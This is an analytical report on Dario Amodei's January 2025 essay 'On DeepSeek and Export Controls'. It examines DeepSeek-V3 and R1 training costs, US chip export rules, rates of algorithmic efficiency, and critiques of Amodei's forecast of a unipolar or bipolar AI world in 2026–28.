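# Dario Amodei's essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" (January 2025)

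## What happened in January 2025 and what the essay set out to show

On 29 January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released AI models that came close to the best American ones and had apparently cost a few million dollars to build. Amodei concluded that US export controls now mattered more than before, whereas many commentators had concluded that the controls had failed. These rules forbid the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China or require a license for it.

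### From DeepSeek-V3 to the sell-off

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in 2015 and DeepSeek in 2023. The fund had bought AI chips early and in bulk. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the fund held more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many.

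On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model that anyone could download. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's engineers reported performance comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also reported that training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. This final-run cost covered the computing for the training run that produced the released model, and the engineers noted that it excluded earlier research and experiments. News reports nevertheless described V3 as a model that cost less than $6 million to build.

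R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek said the model performed on par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and released it for free under a licence that allows commercial use. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app on Apple's US App Store.

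That day, a Monday, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history, according to *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, a CNBC story carried by NBC DFW. Shares in Broadcom, another chip company, also fell 17%, Oracle's fell 14%, and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Fortune's *DeepSeek what it means for tech stocks AI startups* (2025) reports that US-listed shares of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, fell more than 15%.

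Two conclusions spread that week. Investors were acting on the first, that if a good model costs $6 million, the billions American companies were spending on chips are a waste. Analysts at the firm Cantor described "fears of peak spending on GPUs" (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip), but they thought the fears were mistaken and told clients to buy Nvidia. The second conclusion was about export controls. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a Brookings commentary published the same day as Amodei's essay, argued that the controls might be speeding China up, because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them efficiently. Hotham (2025), in *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' exposes holes in US chip curbs*, reported much the same view for the news agency AFP. The phrase "Sputnik moment" came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Trump's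 phrase was "wake-up call", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### Amodei's position, and the op-ed of 6 January

Amodei wrote as both a researcher and a competitor. He had led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog. Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, sells the Claude models, and DeepSeek had compared V3 with one of them. In the week of the essay, Anthropic was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $60 billion, according to a CNBC report on NBC DFW. It therefore had a commercial interest in how cheap DeepSeek's models looked and how many chips DeepSeek could buy. Amodei wrote that the export controls were "not a way to duck the competition between the US and China".

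Amodei had also taken a public position before R1 appeared. On 6 January the Wall Street Journal published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), an op-ed he wrote with Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, in Trump's first term. They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering, and they addressed their advice to the incoming administration. Their main complaint was that Chinese firms were getting round the controls by using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import advanced American chips. They wanted such countries to have the chips only if they promised not to help China's AI efforts and their data centres met verifiable security standards. They also asked for exported hardware to be tracked and for the largest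 data centres to stay in the US and its closest partners.

The op-ed argued that the controls worked, citing the head of a leading Chinese AI firm who had called the chip embargo his main obstacle. It did not name him, but Liang had told an interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### What the chips do, and which ones China could buy

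A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next token (a fragment of a word) with the real one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The training used 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 318 years on a single chip of the kind DeepSeek used. With 2,048 chips, DeepSeek finished in about two months.

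Chips that share a job have to exchange results constantly, so it matters both how fast a chip calculates and how fast it passes data to other chips. In this debate, "compute" means the computing power available to a company, which in practice means the number and quality of its chips.

Training has two stages. The first, pretraining, is usually the larger and teaches the model to predict large amounts of text. The second, reinforcement learning, rewards correct answers, for instance to mathematics problems, which trains the model to reason in written steps. V3 comes almost entirely from the first stage, which took about 96% of its chip hours. R1 is V3 with the second stage added. Amodei stresses that the second stage was still new in January 2025, when companies were spending so little on it that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains.

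The chips in question belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and three versions matter.

| Chip | Compared with the H100 | Sale to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | – | Illegal since its release |
| H800 | Nearly equal in computing power, slower links between chips | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Much weaker for training, better suited to running finished models | Still legal in January 2025 |

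RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) puts the H20's computing performance at 6.7 times below the H100's.

These differences follow from US export rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first big round of controls on 7 October 2022 and summarised them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They required licences for advanced chips going to China and for equipment going to factories there that make advanced chips, with a presumption of refusal if the factory was Chinese-owned. They also restricted how Americans could help such factories. A chip was covered only if it exceeded both a threshold for processing power and a threshold for the speed of its links to other chips.

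Nvidia therefore slowed the links without reducing processing power. Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia turned the A100 into the A800 by blowing fuses already built into the chip. The H800 required some redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until 17 October 2023, when BIS published *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The new test was based only on computing power, as the manufacturers' association NAM explained in *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions*. It included a "performance density threshold", which officials told Export Compliance Daily would catch the A800 and H800. The H20 stayed below the new limits.

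The Biden administration issued a flurry of further updates before it left office, as CSET noted. On 13 January 2025, a week after the op-ed, the bureau announced a framework for AI diffusion in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The framework required a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world and for the unpublished parameters of certain advanced models, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). It therefore covered the foreign data centres that had worried Amodei and Pottinger. A companion rule required chip manufacturers to check their customers more carefully, after reports that TSMC had made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted AI chip dies for the Chinese company Huawei. Most of the diffusion framework never came into force. The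 bureau later decided to rescind it and not to enforce the requirements due on 15 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### The argument in four steps

Amodei begins by defining two terms. The scaling curve is the relation between what a company spends on training a model and how well the model performs. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A compute multiplier is an improvement that gives the same performance for a fraction of the compute, so a 2x multiplier cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Companies find such improvements all the time, most of them small.

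1. DeepSeek's costs were on trend. Amodei guesses that the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. V3 was somewhat weaker than American models from a year earlier and cost less to train, which is what such a trend predicts. R1 repeated what OpenAI had done with o1, at a moment when several companies could do so cheaply.

2. Powerful AI will still need millions of chips. By this Amodei means AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", which he expects most likely in 2026 or 2027, at a cost of at least tens of billions of dollars. Cheaper training does not lower the bill, because companies put every saving into a smarter model. And since DeepSeek's savings were on trend, forecasts of the number of chips had already allowed for them.

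3. China's access to those chips decides between two worlds. American companies will have their millions of chips in any case. If China gets them too, the result is a bipolar world in which both countries have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by turning more of its talent and capital to military uses. If it does not, the world is unipolar, at least for a time: only the US and its allies have powerful AI, and they may be able to make the lead last, because AI can help to build better AI.

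4. Export controls decide China's access. China's own chips will not match American ones any time soon, Amodei holds, so China has to buy or smuggle them. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $10 billion or $100 billion. That leaves well-enforced controls as "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips".

The second step depends on the first, since a real break in the cost trend would undermine the forecast of how many chips powerful AI requires. The fourth is persuasive only if the third is right about the stakes. In Amodei's view, the new development in January was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected savings. DeepSeek had proved that China was a serious competitor, and he saw no reason to lift the controls just because each chip could now do more.

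### What Amodei set aside

Several limits on the argument appear in the footnotes. Amodei takes no position on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI told the New York Times that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Amodei takes DeepSeek at its word about how it trained V3 and about the $6 million figure, while noting that outsiders can check the model's size but not the number of training tokens. For Anthropic's side of the comparison, he says only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train".

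Amodei also corrects his earlier statement in interviews that DeepSeek owned "50,000 H100's", chips it could not have bought legally. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis had reported 50,000 Hopper chips in all, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Amodei calls that statement "subtly incorrect" and thinks the correction changes little.

Amodei does not regard DeepSeek's staff as adversaries. They seem to him "smart, curious researchers", but they answer to an authoritarian government that he wants to keep from military dominance. He adds that people in China should share in the medical and scientific benefits of powerful AI. Willison was struck that the essay never mentions that DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters for anyone to use, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did with their leading models.

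Within days, CNBC reported on the essay, as did 404 Media in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, and analysts at CSET and CSIS in Washington drew on its account of falling costs. Amodei discussed the same themes in an interview with Jordan Schneider that Lawfare carried on 5 February 2025. According to ChinaTalk, Schneider's own outlet, Amodei also used the interview to address Chinese engineers and DeepSeek.

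## Whether DeepSeek's models were cheaper than the trend predicted

Amodei compares V3's training cost with what he expected it to be. He bases that expectation on three patterns in AI development, which he calls dynamics, and on a guess about how fast training costs fall.

### Three dynamics

One dynamic is scaling. On the made-up curve in Amodei's essay, each tenfold increase in spending raises a model's score on coding tasks by 20 percentage points. He thinks that in practice another tenfold increase may be the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's. Another dynamic is the discovery of efficiency gains called compute multipliers. Amodei says every leading company finds them regularly, with many of about 1.2x, some of about 2x and an occasional one of about 10x. They compound, so four of 1.2x roughly halve the cost of a given model.

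Cheaper training does not necessarily reduce spending. Suppose a company has $10 million and finds a 2x multiplier. It can build the 40% model for $5 million and save the rest, or spend the full $10 million on a model that would have cost $20 million before, which scores about 46% on Amodei's curve. He says companies choose the better model because a smarter system is worth so much to them, and that only their finances limit them. This is a claim about demand, and the curve does not imply it. A company whose customers would not pay for the extra six points would save the $5 million.

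Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to *Our latest work*, a running list from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Some of that spending pays for serving customers rather than for training. A newer model does not always take more compute to train, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it focused on the stages after pretraining and applied them to a smaller model.

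In the remaining dynamic, companies occasionally find something new to scale, as they did with reinforcement learning in 2024, and their models then improve quickly for a while. Progress since then fits this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models.

### Where the fourfold trend comes from

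Amodei starts from an efficiency gain of 1.68x a year, which he credits to a paper his team published at OpenAI in 2020. That paper, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, is about image classifiers, not language models. Hernandez and Brown calculated how many operations later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images each design had to process. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. Efficiency had therefore doubled every 16 months, which is 2^(12/16), or 1.68x, a year.

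For machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in efficiency over three years, or almost fourfold a year. They warned that they had few data points and could not tell how far the rates would apply to other tasks.

A count of operations leaves out savings from cheaper chips, busier chips and less precise arithmetic. Amodei points out that the 1.68x figure excludes efficiency and hardware, adds that progress has probably sped up, and guesses that the number today is "maybe ~4x/year". He doesn't explain how he reached that estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post by someone who says they have no experience of training language models, argues that Amodei is probably counting some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, the larger cluster runs at 40% of its capacity instead of 60%, and engineers get it back to 60%. Counting that recovery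 as a 1.5x gain, on top of the gain from the new chips, overstates the total. The post also says that 4x a year compounds to about 16,000x over seven years, far more than known improvements in algorithms can explain.

This is a fair criticism of 4x as a measure of algorithmic progress. It matters less for Amodei's comparison, which is in dollars and so includes savings from any source. But V3's H800 chips belong to the same generation as the H100, so the model could have gained little from newer hardware, and DeepSeek had to find nearly all of its savings in software.

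Later estimates scatter widely around Amodei's guess:

- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability. The compute needed for a given capability fell about 6x a year, but the answer ranged from 1x to 50x depending on which of Meta's Llama models they used to calibrate the scale.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) works from what companies charge for using their models. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it arrives at about 3x.
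- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, followed a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible on fixed data, and got 1.6x.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. Depending on how one averages, the rate is 16x or 60x.
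- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey from February 2026, offers a best guess of 10x with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Its writer, Anson Ho, adds that the guess might change with what he had for breakfast.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) traced most of the gains they could account for up to 2023 to two changes: the switch to the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger, so a contest between small models will show slow progress. MIRI's high figure is for developers catching up, which is easier than leading because they can copy methods and train on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek was also catching up when it built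 V3, so the faster rates are arguably the better yardstick for that model.

### The on-trend calculation

If costs fall 4x a year, Amodei would expect a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o to have become three to four times cheaper by January 2025. He puts V3 behind those models by "~2x on the scaling curve", meaning that twice the compute would have closed the gap. A fourfold drop in cost combined with that twofold gap means V3 could have cost an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier and still have been on trend. Amodei concludes that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

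Nobody outside Anthropic can test this directly, because Amodei gives Sonnet's cost only as "a few $10M's". It is possible to work backwards, however, and ask how much Sonnet must have cost for V3 to have beaten the trend. This check is not in the essay, and two of its inputs, the 4x and the 2x, are Amodei's guesses. The other main input is DeepSeek's reported $5.576 million:

threshold = $5.576 million × (yearly rate)^(months ÷ 12) × 2

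If training costs fall by a factor of 4 each year and the two models are 12 months apart, DeepSeek-V3 was exactly on trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $45 million to train. V3 was more expensive than the trend predicted if Sonnet cost $30 million, and cheaper if Sonnet cost $50 million.

A year is too long by Amodei's own dates, though. Anthropic trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, so elsewhere in the essay he puts the gap at seven to ten months. Over that time, a 4x annual trend lowers costs by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. Doubling that factor because V3 is weaker than Sonnet gives 4.5 to 6.3. V3 therefore beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than a threshold of between $25 million and $35 million. Amodei's figure for Sonnet, "a few $10M's", could be above or below that threshold. He is right that V3 did not even reach the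 trend if Sonnet cost $20 million, but V3 beat the trend if Sonnet cost $40 million.

The result also depends on the yearly rate. The table uses the other estimates of that rate, with the gap of seven to ten months and the factor of two unchanged. These estimates measure different things, so they are only rough proxies for a trend in dollars.

| Yearly rate | Estimate from | V3 beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than |
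| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6x | Gundlach | $15–17 million |
| 3x | *The Price of Progress* | $21–28 million |
| 4x | Amodei | $25–35 million |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | $32–50 million |
| 10x | Epoch AI | $43–76 million |
| 16x | MIRI (lower figure) | $56–112 million |

The factor of two that allows for V3 being weaker than Sonnet matters just as much. If V3 was Sonnet's equal, every threshold halves. At 4x a year, V3 would then have beaten the trend unless Sonnet cost less than about $13–18 million, which is too little to be called "a few" tens of millions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives mixed test results. V3 led on competition programming and, among models that do not reason at length, on mathematics, but it came slightly behind Sonnet on engineering tasks. Amodei says that Sonnet is much better at real-world coding and is ahead in many internal tests, which outsiders cannot see.

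So Amodei's numbers do not establish that V3 fell short of the trend, but they support his larger point. If Sonnet cost between $20 million and $50 million, V3 was within about a factor of two of the trend in either direction, far less than the factor of hundreds that the headlines implied.

V3 looks better against Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta published training figures. That model, released in July 2024, took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, 11 times V3's total, and performed about as well or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Five months of progress at 4x a year would explain only a 1.8-fold difference. Most of the rest comes from V3's design, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, also 11 times as many.

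Amodei predicted that American companies would "soon follow suit". OpenAI did so in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a model of 120 billion parameters that uses about 5 billion for each token. Training it took 2.1 million H100 hours, according to figures collected in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

### V3's engineering

V3 and gpt-oss share a design called a mixture of experts. Large parts of the network consist of many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each token (eight, in V3). This lets the model store a great deal while doing little arithmetic per token. But routers tend to pick the same experts too often, which overloads some chips and leaves others underused. Engineers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek relied mainly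 on a small adjustable bonus for each expert, which it lowered for overloaded experts and raised for underused ones after every training step.

Experts are on different chips, so the chips have to exchange data constantly. V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating, but DeepSeek wrote a schedule that does both at once and hides nearly all of the delay. This was valuable on the H800, which has slow links. DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, in theory twice as fast as with the usual 16-bit ones, and kept higher precision for the sensitive parts. In trials on two smaller models, the loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the consultancy SemiAnalysis were less impressed by the use of 8-bit numbers, writing in *DeepSeek Debates* that leading American labs had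 trained with them for some time.

Amodei singles out the mixture of experts and the key-value cache. The key-value cache stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to compute them again, and in a long conversation it fills the chip's memory. DeepSeek compresses each entry into a short list of numbers and reconstructs what it needs from that list. Patel and colleagues say this shrinks the cache by 93.3%. The compression mostly makes a finished model cheaper to run, and DeepSeek had already introduced it in V2 in May 2024.

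### The final run and the company's budget

V3's $5.576 million has three parts: $5.328 million for pretraining, $0.238 million for extending the length of text the model can handle, and $0.01 million for post-training. The sum omits salaries, as well as the earlier research and experiments that DeepSeek's engineers acknowledged leaving out. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 also learned some of its reasoning in post-training from a model of the R1 series, and the $10,000 for post-training can hardly have paid for training that model as well.

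The chip-hour figures are more certain than the dollar figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* uses general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours for a model like V3, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price for computing. The agreement on hours makes DeepSeek's figure plausible but doesn't prove it, since the prediction relies on DeepSeek's own count of training tokens.

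Outsiders know less about the company's total spending. Amodei takes the reported 50,000 Hopper chips, values them at about $1 billion, and guesses that the major American AI companies had two to three times as many. He says he cannot be certain the report is true. Two days after the essay, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave a fuller estimate of about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s and an unstated number of H20s, with $1.6 billion spent on servers and $944 million on operating them. They say they are confident of a more modest claim, that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The two estimates are not independent, because Amodei's figure of 50,000 chips also came from SemiAnalysis.

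Comparing the cost of one company's final training run with another's whole budget can mislead in either direction. DeepSeek looks hundreds of times cheaper when V3's $6 million is set against an American company's billions, but dozens of times more expensive when its own $1.6 billion is set against Sonnet's tens of millions. The $1.6 billion also overstates the cost of V3, because DeepSeek and High-Flyer used the chips included in that figure for research, serving users and trading as well.

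Bank of America called the $5.58 million figure "misleading" because of what it leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Patel and colleagues liken it to quoting one part of a product's bill of materials as the entire cost. They add that Anthropic would not have needed to raise billions if training Sonnet had been its only expense. V3's training run cost perhaps a ninth to a quarter as much as Sonnet's, but DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as Amodei thinks a major American company had.

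### R1 and the "crossover point"

Nvidia's shares fell after R1's release, but Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and should have drawn the attention a month earlier. He regarded R1 as a repeat of o1 and suspected it became famous partly because it showed users its chain of reasoning, whereas o1 showed only the answer.

He attributes the quick catch-up to a "crossover point" at which the second stage was still cheap, so any company with a strong pretrained model could produce a good reasoning model. He expected that few would be able to follow once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions or billions on this stage. Patel and colleagues argue similarly and note that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, a cheaper reasoning model released a month before R1, caused far less excitement. Epoch AI adds that copying may have helped. If software improves several times a year, a delay of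 a few months is unsurprising, especially if DeepSeek trained on the outputs of stronger models.

Amodei guessed that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". The R1 paper did not mention compute, which Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis took as a sign that DeepSeek had more chips than it wanted to reveal. When Nature published the paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of producing R1 from V3 at $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3's final run. If DeepSeek's accounting can be trusted, this figure supports Amodei's guess, but it doesn't show how many chips the company had.

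Some readers thought Amodei had overlooked DeepSeek's most interesting result, R1-Zero. DeepSeek had released this model as well as R1, and had trained it from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, quoted the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, who considered R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1". The commenter asked whether the big labs had already known that this training method would work or whether Amodei was deliberately playing down the result.

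The essay does not mention R1-Zero, and that omission weakens Amodei's judgement that R1 was of little scientific interest, but not his account of costs. If models can learn to reason without worked examples, companies need fewer people to write those examples, and compute makes up a larger share of what the second stage of training requires.

Amodei said the crossover would end "rapidly" but gave no date. It had not ended by June 2025, when the Chinese company MiniMax released its reasoning model M1. MiniMax ran M1's reinforcement learning stage on 512 H800s for three weeks, which cost $0.53 million according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*.

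## The forecast of a unipolar or bipolar world in 2026–27

If DeepSeek's savings were on trend, powerful AI will still require the millions of chips that Amodei expected before V3. He bases his forecast for 2026–27 on this requirement. He says several American companies will "definitely" have millions of chips by then, so the world will be bipolar if China has them too and unipolar, at least for a time, if it doesn't.

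Amodei's figures of millions of chips, tens of billions of dollars and a date of 2026–27 are consistent with one another. At $20,000 a chip, the price implied by his valuation of DeepSeek's chips, a million would cost $20 billion and two million $40 billion. His guess about the major American companies implies that each had 100,000 to 150,000 chips. To own a million, each would need about seven to ten times as many. If their chip counts quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's compute spending does according to Epoch AI, they would reach a million between June and September 2026 and two million the following winter. This is only a rough check, because it applies one company's later growth rate to all of them.

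Amodei treats millions of chips as a threshold that a country either reaches or misses. His own cost trend suggests that having fewer chips has a more gradual effect. If the compute required for a given level of performance falls fourfold a year, a country with a tenth as many chips as the leading country reaches that level about 20 months later. The importance of that delay depends on how the leading country uses the time.

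### Whether powerful AI would arrive by 2027

In *AI Geopolitics debate!*, Gary Marcus, a writer on AI and long-standing critic of language models, called 2026–27 "made up dates" and offered Amodei a $100,000 bet that AI smarter than almost all humans would not exist by the end of 2027. He also doubted that such AI requires millions of chips, arguing that because the human brain runs on about 20 watts, hundreds or even dozens might be enough with the right software.

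The brain shows that an efficient mind is possible, but not that engineers will soon work out how to build one. Still, the doubt about chips is a bigger problem for Amodei's policy than the bet is. If powerful AI comes late but takes millions of chips, export controls could still determine who gets it, although China would have longer to develop its own chips. If a few dozen chips are enough, no export control can keep powerful AI from China.

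Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, wrote in a 2025 reply to Amodei that people in AI governance had been telling him since 2017 that artificial general intelligence was two years away. He repeated the point in May 2026 in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, and argued that even if the AI arrives on time, economies and armies will be slow to absorb it, as they are with any general-purpose technology. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, who leads in 2027 matters little, and the long-run drawbacks of export controls, such as a more independent Chinese chip industry, matter more.

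Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, could shorten the whole process. Ding considers this, though a reader replied that he was dismissing it. Ding points to OpenAI's attempt to build a software product without hand-written code, where a team of three engineers spent their Fridays for a while cleaning up "AI slop" and had to reorganise their jobs around the AI. An army would find such a reorganisation much harder. The example makes a delay likely but doesn't show how long it would be, and the delay surely differs between uses. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May, reports that the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with the company's Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. Software can spread that quickly because it doesn't require new factories.

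AI has advanced a lot since the forecast. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the big AI companies' software. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he added that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

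The date has been harder to meet. In March 2025, Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported that Amodei expected powerful AI "as early as next year". In May 2026, Anthropic wrote only that it "may be close at hand". On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI could not yet build its own successor without human involvement, but might soon be able to. Lifland, who models AI progress for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He still placed the automation of nearly all white-collar work, a milestone close to Amodei's definition of powerful AI, in the future. The forecast and Marcus's bet both run until the end of 2027.

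Anthropic's paper uses ratios to compare American and Chinese computing power. According to one analysis, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. These ratios support Amodei's expectation of a large American advantage, but they do not show whether several companies each own millions of chips.

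### Who would gain from parity

Amodei doubts that a bipolar world would stay balanced, because he thinks it "likely" that China could put more talent and capital into military uses of AI. This, together with China's large industrial base and unspecified "military-strategic advantages", could give it a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". He gives no figures to support these claims.

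Ding does give figures, and they support the opposite conclusion. He argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is better at developing technologies than at getting people to use them. For example, it has strong cloud-computing companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. In a forthcoming paper, Ding also finds that China lags well behind the US in sharing technology, facilities and staff efficiently between industry and the military.

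Cloud adoption by businesses is only indirect evidence about drones, though. Anthropic's paper has a more direct example, in which the Chinese military buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but buying a model doesn't show that the military can use it well. Ding's evidence makes Amodei's "likely" look too strong, at least as a claim about how well China would apply AI, but it does not affect the claim about industry.

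Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that a country with high benchmark scores still needs minerals, parts, factories and trained engineers to produce drones. If so, China's factories would be an advantage when the US and China have equally capable AI, as Amodei says, but also in the unipolar world, where he leaves them out. A country with the best models and too few factories might not take the "commanding and long-lasting lead" he describes.

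### Whether an American lead would last

Amodei is more careful about the unipolar world, calling it "unclear" whether it would last and saying only that AI's help in building better AI might make the lead durable. According to Anthropic's paper, this could happen because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find more algorithmic improvements, an advantage that compounds as models take over more of the research.

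By September 2026, Amodei had reported that this process had begun across the industry, so its start is not yet evidence that one company or country is pulling away from the rest.

Theft could end a lead much sooner. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, on LessWrong, calls the unipolar step the "one thing" that "seems wrong". A trained model is a set of computer files, so a spy who copied them would have the model without needing the chips that trained it. China would still need chips to run the stolen model. If it had few, it could run only a small "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's term for powerful AI. It would also have to steal the next model when that came out.

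Even so, Amodei's conclusion depends on American companies guarding their models well, which the 2025 essay does not discuss. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The main reasons, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (parameters). Nearly two years after the essay, Amodei did not think his own company's security was good enough for its next model.

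Bauschard adds that a large lead might provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. He cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. China would have more reason to act early if it expected the lead to last, as Amodei does.

Others question whether the US should have such a lead at all. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Amodei is wrong to judge countries by whether they are autocratic. Autocracy affects a country's own citizens most, it says, and everybody else should care about whether the country is aggressive. Amodei does write in the 2025 essay that China's government "has behaved aggressively on the world stage", but he gives no examples and does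 not apply the same test to the US.

Amodei wants the American lead in AI to prevent Chinese military dominance, but not to deny people in China the civilian benefits of powerful AI. He doesn't explain how to separate the military uses from the civilian ones. China could import medicines designed by American AI, but if it had the AI itself, it could also use that AI for weapons.

### The scenarios for 2028

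Anthropic's May 2026 paper places the two possible worlds in 2028 instead of 2026–27. In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, the US has closed the gaps in its export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. Chinese models reach the 2028 American level in 2029 or 2030, and the delay gives democracies time to set rules for AI. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts AI to use faster than the US does and sells cheap models and data centres to much of the world.

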